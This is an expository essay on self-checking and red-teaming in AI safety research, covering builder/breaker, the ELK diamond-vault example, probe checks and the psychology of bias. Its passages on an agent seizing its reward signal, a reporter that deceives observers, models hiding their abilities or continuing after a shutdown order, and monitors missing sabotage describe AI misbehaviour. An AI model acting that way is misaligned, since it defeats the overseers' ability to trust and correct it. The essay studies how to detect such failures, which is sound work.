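# Finding flaws in one's own work: self-checking in AI safety research and what it costs in motivation

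## What self-checking is and why AI safety research demands it

Self-checking means deliberately looking for flaws in one's own results, methods or arguments. For example, a researcher who has built a lie detector for language models might check whether it has only learned the phrasing of her test questions. Every science requires some self-checking, but AI safety research, which studies how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, requires a great deal. Companies and governments rely on its results when they decide what to release, and a mistake may stay hidden until someone has relied on it.

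Red-teaming means attacking a system, plan or argument to find its weaknesses. The term comes from American military exercises in which a red team played the enemy. In AI safety, a typical red team spends days trying to prompt a new model into explaining how to make a weapon.

Such attacks are necessary because people are prone to overconfidence and confirmation bias. Overconfidence is being surer of a claim or plan than its track record warrants, as when a team gives its new safeguard a 95% chance of holding although half of its earlier ones broke within a month. Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek and favour evidence for what one already believes. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a developer who thinks a model is harmless and so may test it on stand-in tasks that are unlikely to reveal the danger.

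A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. Barrett and colleagues work through an example whose top claim is that deploying an AI system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Two narrower claims support it, that the system would not help attackers carry out conventional cyberattacks and that it poses no risk of novel ones. In a lower branch, which they invented for illustration, the developer claims it can detect a new type of attack and take the model offline within seven days. Part of the evidence is a successful test of the emergency protocol, which counts only if the test resembled a real emergency. A critic might object that staff will not follow the protocol under pressure. Safety engineers call such an objection a defeater. A critic can raise one by denying the claim itself, questioning the quality of the evidence, or accepting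 the evidence but denying that it supports the claim.

### Who does the checking

"We red-teamed the argument" can mean three different things. The author, working alone, may have looked for flaws in it. The team may have assigned a colleague to play devil's advocate, arguing against the work regardless of their own view. Or someone with no part in the work and no stake in its success may have reviewed it.

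The author knows things the paper leaves out, such as which runs failed, which threshold changed after the data came in, and which step is based on a hunch. A colleague assigned to check the work knows the project's background but shares many of its assumptions, and may raise objections out of duty and drop them at the first decent answer. An independent reviewer has the least background and the least reason to want the result to be true. Some reviewers are more independent than others. An internal reviewer is on a separate team in the same company, while an external reviewer works elsewhere, though the company may still pay for the review and choose which documents to hand over.

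### Where the demand comes from

The worry that researchers grow attached to their own ideas is much older than AI. In *The Method of Multiple Working Hypotheses* (1890), the geologist Thomas Chamberlin compared a researcher's feeling for a theory to a parent's feeling for a child. He wrote that the affection begins as soon as someone offers an original explanation that seems satisfactory. The researcher may believe he holds the explanation provisionally, but he is "lovingly tentative" about it, dwelling on the facts that fit and neglecting the others without noticing. A premature explanation becomes a tentative theory, then an adopted one, then a ruling one that directs what he looks for.

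Chamberlin's remedy was for the investigator to adopt every reasonable explanation at once, so that none could become the favourite. His example was the origin of the Great Lakes basins, which some geologists attributed to old river valleys, others to glacial scouring, and others to sagging of the earth's crust. Chamberlin thought all three had contributed, and that a geologist devoted to one was unlikely to work out how much each had done.

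In *Cargo Cult Science*, a graduation address at the California Institute of Technology, the physicist Richard Feynman (1974) said that experimenters should report everything that might make their results invalid, including rival explanations and how they ruled them out. His first principle was that you must not fool yourself, because you are the easiest person to fool. He gave the example of measuring the electron's charge. Robert Millikan's famous measurement was slightly too low because he used a wrong value for the viscosity of air, and the values later physicists published rose only gradually towards the right figure. By Feynman's account, those who got a number well above Millikan's searched until they found a reason to distrust it, while those who got a number near his did not look so hard. These physicists were checking their own work, but the error persisted because they checked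 results that disagreed with Millikan's more thoroughly than results that agreed.

The third root is computer security, which AI safety researchers cite most readily. In *The Security Mindset*, the cryptographer Schneier (2008) wrote that good engineers think about how to make things work, whereas security people think about how to make them fail. He describes a liquid with a unique identifier that owners paint on their valuables to prove ownership, and says his first idea was to paint it on someone else's valuables and call the police.

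Self-checking includes questioning the assumptions a defence depends on, as well as imagining attacks. *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a fictional dialogue from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, contrasts two ways of protecting a file of passwords. A worried programmer hides the file, encrypts it, then hides the key. A better designer stores only a one-way hash of each password, a scrambled form that lets the computer check a password without keeping a copy. The programmer's defence blocks the attacks he thought of, but it still depends on nobody being able to read the file. The designer identified that assumption and stopped depending on it. For a safety argument, this means looking for the premise whose failure would invalidate the argument and, where possible, rebuilding the argument without it.

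Arbital's *AI safety mindset*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, likewise argues that researchers should presume every idea flawed, including their own next one, until it has survived a sustained attack, and should not wait for outsiders to attack it. But Schneier, writing in the same tradition, warns in *Schneier's Law* that anyone can devise a cipher they cannot break themselves, and that people usually mistake this for evidence that nobody can break it. The evidence he would accept is years of analysis by the best cryptographers. An author who has attacked her own scheme and found no flaws has therefore learned something, but how much depends on how good she is at breaking schemes.

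### Why AI safety is a hard case

Programmers often discover a mistake when the program crashes. Many mistakes in AI safety give no such signal, or give it late, because the claim concerns rare behaviour or a model that does not exist yet. Security has the same problem. In *Security in the Real World*, Schneier argues that no amount of beta testing will find a security flaw, since a product can pass its functional tests and still be insecure. Likewise, a monitor that misses well-hidden sabotage by an AI system looks the same, day to day, as one with no sabotage to catch.

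Even when an experiment gives researchers feedback, it may measure something other than what they meant to test. *Lessons from a Chimp*, by Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (2025), examines research on "scheming", the covert and strategic pursuit of goals that people did not intend. In one widely cited experiment, researchers instructed a model to give wrong answers to questions about hazardous subjects. It did, and they warned evaluators about models that hide their abilities. Summerfield and colleagues reply that the result fits a more ordinary explanation, that models tend to follow instructions. They object similarly to experiments in which a model receives orders both to finish a task at all costs and to shut itself down, and sometimes carries on with the task. As a control, they suggest testing a similar conflict in a harmless scenario. Researchers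 would tell a model to recommend one dessert, let it learn that another is better, and see whether it wavers in the same way. If it does, the original experiment may have measured a response to contradictory instructions rather than a wish to survive.

Summerfield and colleagues do not claim that scheming is impossible, and they credit some of the field's papers with good controls. But they suspect that researchers who fear dangerous AI may read danger into ambiguous behaviour, especially in a small community whose members write papers together. They infer this from general psychology and the make-up of the field, and did not measure anyone's bias. Confirmation bias can also work in the other direction, by reassuring a developer who expects to find no scheming.

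A single missed flaw can also undo work that is otherwise sound. Schneier's *Why Cryptography Is Harder Than It Looks* compares security to a chain, which one weak link can break. A bug in the random-number generator broke the security of Netscape, an early web company. The dialogue from MIRI uses a numerical example to show why a long run of successes gives so little assurance. A program that accepts one kilobyte of input has about 10^2,400 possible inputs. If 10^100 of them made it misbehave, a tester who tried a billion random inputs a second would not hit one before the end of the universe, but an intelligent attacker who understood the program might go straight to one.

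The threat is a search for ways around the safeguards, and the searcher need not be a human enemy. Arbital gives the example of AIXI, a theoretical design for a general AI agent that maximises a numerical reward signal. Its inventor, Marcus Hutter, imagined that the agent's makers would train it to behave by controlling the signal. His student Nick Hay pointed out that the agent could collect more reward by seizing the signal for itself, an option Hutter had not considered and which was enough to defeat his plan.

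The people who write a safety case, or one of the looser risk reports that AI companies publish, often work for the company whose model they are judging, alongside colleagues who are waiting to release it. Barrett and colleagues write of the "inevitable blindspots" of developers assessing their own systems. They add that safety standards for car electronics and aircraft software set how much assurance a given level of risk requires. In early 2025 they knew of no such standard for the most advanced AI models, so developers had to decide for themselves how much assurance was enough. Feynman ended his address by wishing the graduates a job in which they would never have to give up their integrity to keep their position or funding, but many AI safety researchers do not have such a job.

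### How small doubts add up

Suppose that a safety argument has nine steps, that it needs all of them, and that each is 98% likely to be sound. If the steps are independent, so that an error in one makes an error in another no likelier, the chance that the whole argument is sound is

0.98^9 ≈ 0.83.

An author who feels nearly certain of every step should thus expect about a one-in-six chance that something in the argument is wrong. To be 95% sure of all nine steps, she would need to be about 99.4% sure of each. Barrett and colleagues found the same problem in their cyber case, where they would need 99.3% confidence in each component of a fragment with only seven to reach 95% overall. A full safety case has many more components.

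An overconfident author will greatly overestimate the chance that every step is sound. If the author is 98% confident in each of nine steps, but steps of that kind hold up only 90% of the time, the chance that all nine are sound is 39%.

Real steps are seldom independent. When errors tend to occur together, perhaps because several steps rely on the same faulty dataset, the chance that all nine steps are sound rises, though never above 98%. If no two errors coincide, it falls to 82%, which is 100% minus nine 2% chances of error. Backup safeguards, by contrast, become less reliable when their failures tend to occur together. Two monitors that each miss one attack in ten would both miss only one in a hundred if their failures were independent, but if they share a blind spot, they could both miss the same one in ten. The dialogue from MIRI gives the example of seven keys hidden on one computer,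 where an intruder who has found two of them has probably found a way to read the whole disk.

These figures are rough guides, because an argument with a bad step can still have a true conclusion. In one set of interviews cited by Barrett and colleagues, 13 of 19 safety practitioners took a negative view of quantifying confidence and one took a positive view. The arithmetic is more useful for comparing arguments and showing where more checking would help most than for concluding that a model is 83% safe.

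### The author's double position

The ape-language projects of the 1960s and 1970s, which Summerfield and colleagues use as their parallel, show both what helps authors find flaws in their own work and what gets in the way. The parental affection Chamberlin described was almost literal in these projects. Allen and Beatrix Gardner raised the chimpanzee Washoe like their own child, and Francine Patterson called herself the mother of the gorilla Koko; her collaborators regularly accused her of reading too much into Koko's signs. The psychologist Herbert Terrace was also an enthusiast at first, and hoped that his chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, would one day interpret for its wild relatives in Africa. But Terrace documented every exchange between Nim and the trainers, spent long hours reviewing the videos, and found that the trainers had unknowingly prompted the signs. He published the result, and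 funders withdrew from the whole field. Terrace was well placed to find the flaw because he had the recordings and knew the project from inside, but finding it ended the work he had hoped to do. This is a single case, remembered because the author caught the error, so it doesn't show how often authors do.

The person who knows a piece of research best is usually also the most invested in it, and has to stay motivated to do it. A safety project can take months, and most proposals so far have failed to solve the problem they addressed. A researcher who presumes that the next idea is broken must still care enough to develop it. Some people find these two attitudes hard to combine. Emmett Shear, a programmer who had founded his own company, commented under Schneier's essay that he could not build things and think about breaking them on the same day, and that trying gave him a headache.

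People hold roughly three views on self-checking. The first is that researchers should be their own hardest critics, for instance by using the builder/breaker method, which alternates between proposing a solution and describing a concrete case in which it fails. The second is that other people should do the criticism, because authors are too invested in their work to see its flaws and do better work when they are free to build. The third is that authors should criticise their own work, but within limits, because endless fault-finding exhausts them until they stop producing work.

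## The view that researchers should be their own hardest critics

The case for this view starts from the idea that researchers know their own work from the inside, so they know where to look for flaws. Neel Nanda, who works on mechanistic interpretability (the study of what happens inside AI models), makes a related point about supervisors in *My Research Process* (2025). He tells junior researchers that a mentor usually has better general research instincts, but that they know far more about their own problem, so they can sometimes make the better decision.

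The author can also check earliest, before much work has been wasted. She loses an afternoon if she finds a fatal assumption on the day she has the idea, but months if a colleague finds it in the finished draft. If nobody finds it until after a company has built a monitor based on her result, the company will have been unprotected in the meantime without knowing it.

Often nobody but the researcher will look closely at the work. A reviewer usually sees only the finished paper, has a few hours for it and does not rerun the experiments. Nanda guesses that at least half of papers are basically useless because their authors were not sceptical enough. One of his most common reasons for dismissing a paper is that its authors never tested a simple, boring explanation for their results. This is one reader's impression rather than a count, but if it is roughly right, authors are missing flaws they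 could have tested for.

The same guess is a problem for the view, since most of those authors presumably thought they had been careful. Nanda writes that having too little scepticism "just feels like doing research." He has also found that telling people to be more sceptical does little good. Authors need a procedure, and AI safety researchers have developed one for ideas they can so far test only on paper and another for experiments.

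### Builder and breaker

The procedure for paper ideas is builder/breaker. Its best-known description comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on the theory of AI alignment. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, use it on the problem of training an AI system to report what it knows even when people cannot check its answers. Paul Christiano had described his habit of alternating between algorithms and failure stories earlier that year, in *My research methodology* (2021). The ARC report turns it into a game with five steps:

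1. The builder proposes a training strategy.
2. The breaker describes a test case, a possible situation in which the strategy might fail.
3. The builder says what the training ought to produce in that case.
4. The breaker describes something bad that the same training could produce instead.
5. The builder may argue that the breaker's story is implausible, for instance by asking for more and more detail until a contradiction turns up.

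If the builder wins the argument, the breaker looks for another counterexample, and if the breaker wins, the builder needs a new strategy. One person can play both parts. The game ends either with a strategy that holds up on paper and is ready for experiments, or with a test case that defeats every strategy anyone can think of.

Christiano and colleagues reject a strategy if they find a single counterexample, even an unlikely one. They do this because they fear that a method that works on today's models could fail soon after models surpass people, leaving little time to find another. They also think this standard makes the work faster. It is often easier to find one way for an algorithm to fail than to predict how it will behave in practice, and they can try many strategies on paper in the time it would take to implement one. Christiano put the chance of finding a strategy with no plausible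 failure story at 25–50%, and thought that even failing to find one would be useful if it showed which cases make the problem hard.

### The diamond in the vault

The report's running example is the SmartVault, a building that protects a diamond. An AI system operates the building's machinery, often in ways too complicated for people to follow. One part of the system, the predictor, predicts what the security camera would show after a possible sequence of actions. People judge the predicted videos, and the system carries out the actions that lead to a video they like. The danger is that people would approve a plan that swaps the diamond for a fake or tampers with the camera, because its video would look perfect. Yet to predict that video correctly, the predictor must in some sense have worked out that the camera would be showing a false picture. The problem is how to get that knowledge out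 of the predictor.

The builder starts by adding a "reporter", a part of the model that uses the predictor's internal computations to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. People train it on simple situations where they are sure of the answer. They hope it will keep answering honestly when the plans become too complicated for anyone to check.

As a test case, the breaker supposes that the predictor and the people each reason with a different Bayes net, a network of variables linked by probabilities. The builder wants a reporter that translates what the predictor has worked out about the diamond into human terms. But the training could also produce what the report calls a human simulator, which answers with what a person watching the video would believe. People always know the truth on the training questions, so the two reporters give identical answers and nothing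 in the data favours the honest one. When a later plan fools the camera, the human simulator will report that the diamond is safe.

The builder might object that no real neural network is as tidy as a Bayes net. Christiano and colleagues reply that the test case is consistent and physically possible, so a worst-case strategy has to work in it. They also expect a messier model would, if anything, make honest reporting harder to train.

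The builder then repairs the strategy by having a trusted person operate the vault and try to fool other people watching the video. This operator knows what really happened and supplies the answers for training. Suppose the camera software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42, and exploits number 9. An observer thinks of 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign of any of them and concludes that all is well. A reporter that simulates the observer will now give wrong answers during training, while the honest translator will give right ones.

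The breaker responds with a better simulator, which reasons as well as it can with human concepts, like an observer who checks for all hundred weaknesses. It catches number 9 whenever the predictor has detected the trick, so it again matches the honest translator on every training question. Then the AI system finds an attack that uses a fact about transistors that no human knows. Checking with human concepts cannot reveal the attack, and the reporter outputs that the diamond is safe.

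After the first counterexample, the problem seemed to be that observers miss things. The second suggested that people may lack the concepts they need to notice them, which more careful observers cannot fix. The builder next proposes AI assistants that teach the operator new science, and the breaker answers that ordinary training might give the predictor knowledge more efficiently than any process people can follow. After one more attempt, the authors conclude that better data alone will not solve the problem in the worst case, and they turn to penalising features of the reporter itself, such as its complexity or computing time.

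A breaker's failure story can turn out to be impossible. Christiano describes one of his own, in which a model predicts its camera feed by simulating the world at the level of atoms. He then noticed that the computer running the simulation would have to simulate itself, which is impossible in full detail. His relief was brief, because he found a less extreme version of the story that caused the same trouble. In the comments, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah asked him how he decides that a failure story is compelling enough to make him look for a new algorithm. Christiano answered that his bar is low and that he treats a story as plausible until someone proves it implausible.

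Most of the evidence that the method works comes from its users. Christiano and colleagues judged that it had brought them rapid progress, and hoped for much more within a year. They also write that they seldom need to be fully precise before they feel they know who will win a round. This saves time, but it means the same person plays both sides and decides who wins. How far to trust that decision depends on how well people see their own errors, which psychologists have tested.

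The Alignment Research Center (ARC) brought in outsiders to act as builders while it acted as the breaker. *Prizes for ELK proposals* offered $5,000 to $50,000 for a strategy that handled every counterexample so far, so that ARC would need a new one to break it. One group of entries used extra tasks in predicting people to tell a human simulator from an honest translator. *ELK prize results* describes ARC's counterexample, a simulator scrambled so thoroughly that it would do badly on those tasks and escape notice.

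### Breaking as cooperation

A researcher who plays both builder and breaker will see many of her own ideas fail, and may start to resent the breaker. In *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*, the alignment researcher Abram Demski instead treats the game as cooperative. Both players want a plan that will hold, but they guard against different errors. The builder tries to avoid rejecting plans that would work, and the breaker tries to avoid accepting plans that would fail.

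On this view, some counterexamples are much more useful than others. Demski wants the breaker to find a flaw in a proposal's central idea, so that the counterexample rules out as many similar proposals as possible. The human simulator does this, since it is a potential problem for any scheme that trains a model on human judgements. Christiano and colleagues chose not to pursue the counterexample of a reporter that answers every question correctly unless the year is 2022, in which case it says "banana", because they expected ordinary training techniques to deal with it.

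A fussy technical objection can therefore be good news. If the breaker could see that the whole plan was doomed, she should have said so. When she can only object to a detail, the plan has probably survived in outline and needs to be stated more precisely. Demski describes an early game of informal plans and objections, followed by a late game in which both are precise.

He warns against mistaking a breaker's statements for forecasts. Alignment researchers often ask what would happen if an AI system seized control of its own reward signal, as in the objection to AIXI, and a newcomer could conclude that they are sure it will. The breaker means only that training by reward does not rule it out. A plan that relied on the system seizing the signal would be just as fragile, and a breaker would ask what happens if it doesn't.

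Demski also loosens the worst-case rule. A builder can argue that a conclusion is probable, and the players then have to judge how likely the counterexample is. Suppose a plan needs at least one coin in a batch to land heads, and the breaker objects that they might all land tails. With ten coins, the chance of that is 1 in 1,024, which may be too high if failure would be catastrophic. With a billion coins, the chance is small enough for the builder to ignore.

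A builder can also guard against being wrong about an assumption. Demski gives an example with three assumptions, A, B and C, and three arguments for safety, one using A and B, one using B and C, and one using A and C. If any one assumption is false, two of the arguments fail but the other still holds. He calls this a safety margin of one, and adds that people can easily inflate the number by counting weak arguments.

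Several researchers teach the game as an exercise. Trainees in most sciences develop judgement by running experiments and seeing what fails, but nobody can yet run experiments on AI systems far more capable than today's. Repeated rounds of building and breaking are a partial substitute. In one workshop version, participants write a plausible story of how humanity avoids disaster from advanced AI, then add details until they understand how it fails. For example, if someone proposes building an "oracle", a system that makes predictions and never acts, the breaker asks what happens six months later, when a rival company builds a system that does act. The oracle may be safe, but it has not prevented the disaster. A repaired proposal uses the oracle to predict which research projects would be catastrophic and how to persuade the people running them to stop, and the next round starts from there.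 Participants who cannot think of a proposal start by describing a disaster, then look for a way to prevent it. All participants set aside what famous researchers think while they work, to form their own views, but they show the result to other people.

The alignment researcher John Wentworth has run similar workshops at MATS, a mentoring programme for new AI safety researchers, on what he calls the alignment game tree, in which proposals branch into objections and objections into repairs. In Demski's exercise, once players have a vague plan that seems plausible, they also list the words they would have to define before they could judge it properly, such as "agent" or "values". He thinks this list shows which concepts the field most needs to clarify. He also thinks researchers should try the game on the whole problem before settling on one part, because a solution to one part may not fit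 any overall plan.

### The experimenter's version

Researchers who can run experiments have less need to argue about what is plausible. In *How I Think About My Research Process* (2025), Nanda divides a project into choosing a problem, exploring it, testing hypotheses and writing up, and recommends a different kind of scepticism at each stage. During exploration the main danger is settling too early on one or two ideas, so he advises keeping most of one's confidence on "something I haven't thought of yet". Holding a false belief for a few days does little harm at this stage, and he warns that an overly sceptical researcher may never follow a promising hunch far enough to design a good test of it.

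Researchers should be harder on their work once they have a definite hypothesis. In *How I Think About My Research Process*, Nanda says that good researchers are deeply committed to scepticism about their own results, and that this takes constant, active effort. They list other explanations for what they have seen, imagine in turn that each is true, and look for an experiment whose result would differ between them. He also advises asking how to find out as fast as possible that the project is doomed. A quick, rough test that could disprove the idea should usually come before a long one that could only support it. Before writing up, researchers should attack the whole argument again from the viewpoint of a reader who doubts it more than they do.

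He is most suspicious of exciting results, and arithmetic shows why. Suppose researchers test 100 surprising ideas, of which 5 are true, with experiments that confirm 80% of true ideas and 5% of false ones. They will confirm 4 true ideas and about 5 false ones, so more than half of their exciting results will be wrong. If they test 100 unsurprising ideas, half of them true, the same experiments will confirm 40 true ideas and only 2 or 3 false ones.

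### A lie detector with 95% accuracy

Suppose a researcher wants to detect lies from a language model's internal activity. She asks the model 2,000 factual questions, telling it to answer half of them honestly and lie about the rest. She records its activations, the numbers its layers compute as it answers. She then trains a linear probe on them, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of those numbers. On questions she held back from training, the probe distinguishes lies from honest answers with 95% accuracy.

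This is exciting, so she spends five minutes listing what else the probe might have picked up. It may be detecting a superficial difference between the lies and the honest answers, such as length. It may respond to the instruction to lie, which appears in the prompt for every lie and no honest answer. Or it may track whether people would think the answer is false, which nearly always coincides with lying in her data. Before testing each possibility, she writes down which result would make her drop the claim.

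The quickest check takes about an hour. She trains a second classifier on simple features of the written answers, such as length and word choice, without the activations. If it reaches 94%, these features are enough to identify most of the lies in her dataset, and the probe's 95% is hardly evidence of anything about the model's inner workings.

Next she tests whether the probe detects lies or only the instruction to lie. She tells the model to lie about geography and tell the truth about chemistry, then swaps the subjects for the other half of the questions so that the topic doesn't reveal which answers are lies. Every prompt contains an instruction to lie, but only half of the answers are lies. If the probe also flags the honest answers, it was detecting the instruction.

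For the third check, she asks about popular myths, such as the belief that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon. Many people would call the honest answer false, and the model can lie by repeating the myth. If the probe flags the honest answers and not the lies, it has learned to track what people believe. Christiano and colleagues raise the same worry about interpretability. A researcher looking for the neuron that represents whether the diamond is in the room could instead find one that represents whether a human thinks it is.

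A probe that passes all three checks is more likely to be detecting lies, but it may still be a poor alarm. If a deployed model lies in one of every thousand answers, 100,000 answers will contain 100 lies. A probe that is right 95% of the time on both lies and honest answers will catch 95 of those lies and raise 4,995 false alarms, so fewer than 2% of its warnings will be about real lies. A researcher can catch this problem without a reviewer if she habitually asks how her accuracy figure will be used.

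### The "contorted" solution space

In a comment on Demski's post, the alignment researcher Alex Turner (TurnTrout) objected that breaking can mislead researchers. He argued that builder/breaker encourages people to take one speculative danger after another as given, until they are exploring "a tiny and contorted part of solution-space" and have lost touch with the real problem.

An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose a researcher faces five independent objections to a simple design, each with a 20% chance of describing a real problem. If she redesigns to survive all five, she is preparing for a case where all five problems are real, which has about a 3 in 10,000 chance. She may also have discarded a simple design that had a 33% chance of facing none of them. But there is a 67% chance that at least one of the problems is real, so she can't ignore the objections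 and needs to find out which are right.

In Turner's own example, which also involves a diamond, developers first train a network to predict and imitate, then reward it for approaching diamonds. A breaker will say that it might learn to pursue good feedback instead. Turner conjectured that it would not, because a network at that stage has no detailed model of its own training. The first rewards would therefore strengthen its existing concept of a diamond, and a motive built on that concept would make a feedback-seeking one unlikely to develop. He granted that the argument might fail. But it bothered him that researchers tend to react to the breaker's point by concluding that ordinary training by reward won't work and devising something elaborate, when they could be asking under what conditions the danger arises. As an experiment, he proposed finding the concepts behind an imitation-trained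 network's early decisions, then watching how training by reward changes them.

Demski replied that the game already allows this, since the builder can answer a counterexample with an argument like Turner's or run the experiment. He compared the method to searching a tree of possibilities, in which a player who gets stuck on one branch should go back to another that had looked unpromising. He thought that people who treat every counterexample as decisive and never go back are playing badly. Turner partly conceded, saying that he had not distinguished the ideal process from how he believed people usually practise it, and that he was criticising the practice, which he remembered imperfectly. He agreed that his main point was that experiments can settle some of the uncertainty.

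The practice does matter, because the rules make the bad habit easy to fall into. When a failure story counts as plausible until someone proves otherwise, the breaker will win most rounds on paper. The checks on the lie detector are fairer to the builder, since each could come out in her favour. Christiano does not rely on theory alone either. He thought there was perhaps an even chance that no big theoretical insight was coming and that only empirical work would matter, and he wanted both kinds of work done in parallel.

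Turner and Demski still disagreed about what experiments on current models can show. Turner expected such experiments to narrow the uncertainty substantially. Demski doubted that results from today's networks would carry over to far more capable ones, and compared the approach to studying only the near side of a hill to learn what lies beyond it.

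## The view that criticism belongs to someone else

In builder/breaker, one researcher can propose a plan, attack it and decide which side won. People who think criticism belongs to someone else would rather she left the attack to others, partly because she will tend to miss the same flaws each time she looks. When she tested her lie detector, she could only design checks for explanations she had thought of. If most of the lies in her data came from questions about sport and she hadn't considered that, another afternoon of testing would probably not help.

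Her career may also depend on the answer, since a probe that detects lies could earn her a publication or a job and one that detects word choice probably won't. Even if she is honest, this can affect her work, because she may stop looking for flaws a little sooner when she likes the result, as Feynman thought the physicists after Millikan did.

There is also a more ambitious argument that a research community does better when authors believe in and argue for their ideas while other people test them. Psychologists and philosophers have developed this argument in some detail, mostly without AI in mind.

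### Why an author's own checks stop helping

Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a result has a 20% chance of containing a serious flaw and that each check finds half of the flaws present. Out of 100 such results, 20 are flawed. A first check exposes 10 of them, so 90 results pass and 10 of those are still flawed, or 11%. After a second clean check the figure is 5 in 85, or 6%, and after a third it is 2.5 in 82.5, or 3%. In general, after k clean checks the chance of a flaw is

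(0.2 × 0.5^k) / (0.2 × 0.5^k + 0.8).

This assumes that an author who has missed a flaw twice is as likely to spot it on the third attempt as on the first. Suppose instead that she would miss half of all flaws however often she looked. Then 10 of the 20 flawed results would pass all her checks. Even if she catches the other 10, 90 results will remain, so her own checks cannot bring the chance that a remaining result is flawed below 11%. A second person who finds half of the flaws she cannot see will then lower that chance to 6% in one pass.

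That person needs different blind spots. If a close colleague is also blind to eight of those ten flaws, and finds one of the other two, 9 of the remaining 89 results (10%) are still flawed. *Value of independence between experts* makes the same point about groups, which are less likely to accept a mistaken hypothesis when their members criticize it from a wider range of viewpoints. AI safety researchers who trained together and write papers together may catch fewer of each other's mistakes than the same number of more independent researchers would.

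This estimate depends heavily on the share of flaws the author can't see, which is a guess here. If that share were a tenth, she could reduce the chance of a remaining flaw to about 2% by herself, and a second checker would have little left to find.

### Reasoning as a tool for argument

The argumentative theory of reasoning offers an explanation for why people are so bad at seeing their own mistakes. In *Why do humans reason?* (2011), the cognitive scientists Mercier and Sperber argue that reasoning evolved mainly to let people persuade each other and to protect them from being fooled. The traditional assumption is that it exists to improve the thinker's own beliefs. They use "reasoning" to mean finding and weighing reasons for a conclusion, as opposed to the quick inferences people make without noticing.

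A listener cannot take everything on trust, because speakers are sometimes mistaken or dishonest. A distrusted speaker can offer reasons, and the listener can judge whether they support the claim. Both benefit because true information gets through more often. If this is what reasoning is for, we would expect people to be one-sided when they produce arguments, because they want support for their own claims, and more even-handed when they evaluate other people's arguments, because accepting a bad one harms them. Confirmation bias would then be a normal part of making a case.

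Some of the evidence comes from a puzzle in which an experimenter has a rule for sequences of three numbers and reveals that 2, 4, 6 fits it. Participants propose other sequences, learn whether each one fits, and try to work out the rule. Someone who suspects "ascending even numbers" will typically try 8, 10, 12, which would also fit if the rule were "any ascending numbers", so the test cannot distinguish the two. Mercier and Sperber regard this as a sensible way to test most everyday hunches. But they find it striking that fewer than one in ten participants tried to disprove their own guesses even when experimenters told them to. More people tried to disprove a guess, and they gave it up more readily, when it seemed to come from somebody else.

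Another puzzle shows four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. The visible sides are E, K, 4 and 7, and participants must choose which cards to turn over to test the rule that a vowel always has an even number on its back. The answer is E and 7, since only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule. About 10% of people get this right alone, but in one experiment 80% did so after discussing it in groups. They can't all have copied a member who already knew, because if one person in ten solves the puzzle alone, only 41% of groups of five would include such a person. In the transcripts, most participants changed their minds only after others had argued them out of their first answer.

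People also do better at the task when they want the rule to be false. When the rule was an unflattering stereotype about the participants' own group, more than half of them picked the right cards, compared with fewer than 20% of people who had no such reason to want it disproved. The participants evidently could look for counterexamples but needed a reason to. Emmanuel Trouche and colleagues later tested the theory more directly by showing people their own arguments as if someone else had written them.

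Scientific training does not seem to remove the bias. Mercier and Heintz (2013), in *Scientists' Argumentative Reasoning*, describe an experiment in which physical scientists, psychologists and church ministers tried the number puzzle. Fewer than 40% of the scientists found the rule, and many held on to guesses that the experimenter's answers had already ruled out. The ministers were better at questioning their own guesses. Mercier and Heintz point out that the puzzle lay outside the scientists' fields, so they might do better on their own subject.

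Mercier and Sperber conclude that one-sidedness can be efficient. If each member of a group looks for the best case for one solution and the others test it, nobody has to examine every solution from every side. This works when people disagree but have a common interest in the truth. Mercier (2025), in *Reasoning and Argumentation*, still regards this condition as the key to good group discussion. When people agree from the start, each adds another argument for the shared opinion and they all become surer of it. This can happen in a team whose members all want to release a model, or all expect to find scheming. Assigning one of them to object may not change much if nobody really disagrees.

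The card puzzle also has an answer that one person can demonstrate to another in a minute. Groups have a much more mixed record on other kinds of task, and few disputes in AI safety are settled by a demonstration like that. A reviewer who says that a monitor would miss a more capable model's sabotage may be right but unable to prove it to the author.

Evans (2011), in *Reasoning is for thinking, not just for arguing*, accepts that reasoning may have evolved for argument but holds that people have since come to use it for reflection and for weighing the consequences of decisions. If so, a researcher might learn to criticise her own work well. Mercier and Sperber answer that courses in critical thinking, which try to teach people to overcome the bias on their own, have had disappointing results. The case for outside critics requires only the finding that people criticise other people's ideas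 more effectively than their own, so it does not depend on the evolutionary claim.

### Spreading researchers across rival ideas

The philosopher Philip Kitcher, in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990), gave a different reason for tolerating one-sided scientists. He imagined a community of chemists trying to discover the structure of an important molecule. They can either take X-ray photographs of it or guess and build models. Everyone agrees that an individual is more likely to succeed with X-rays, so every chemist, being rational, uses them. But only model-building would have worked, so they never find the structure.

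In Kitcher's model, each method has a ceiling p, its chance of success with unlimited staff. In the simplest version, n people give it a chance of p(1 − e^(−kn)), where k measures how quickly the method responds to extra people. The first few recruits therefore add much more than later ones. He assumes that at most one of the methods can succeed, so the community's chance is the sum of the two. With N chemists in all, the best number to put on X-rays is

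n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k,

where p₁ is the ceiling for X-rays and p₂ the ceiling for models.

In an invented example, there are 100 chemists, and the chance of success has a ceiling of 50% for X-rays and 30% for models. With k = 0.1, each new recruit closes about a tenth of the remaining gap to the ceiling. If everyone uses X-rays, the community has a 50% chance of success. The formula puts 53 chemists on X-rays and 47 on models, which raises the chance to 79%.

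Kitcher then supposes that the chemists care only about winning a prize, and that everyone using the successful method is equally likely to get it. With all 100 on X-rays, each has a 0.5% chance. The first to switch to models would have nearly a 3% chance, because nobody else would be using that method. Others follow until 63 are on X-rays and 37 are on models, when nobody can improve their chances by switching. The community's chance of success is again about 79%, almost as high as a perfect planner could make it.

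The result can fail if a method makes no progress until enough people work on it. A single researcher who switched from X-rays would then achieve almost nothing, so nobody switches. Kitcher's remedy is a laboratory director who can move a whole team at once.

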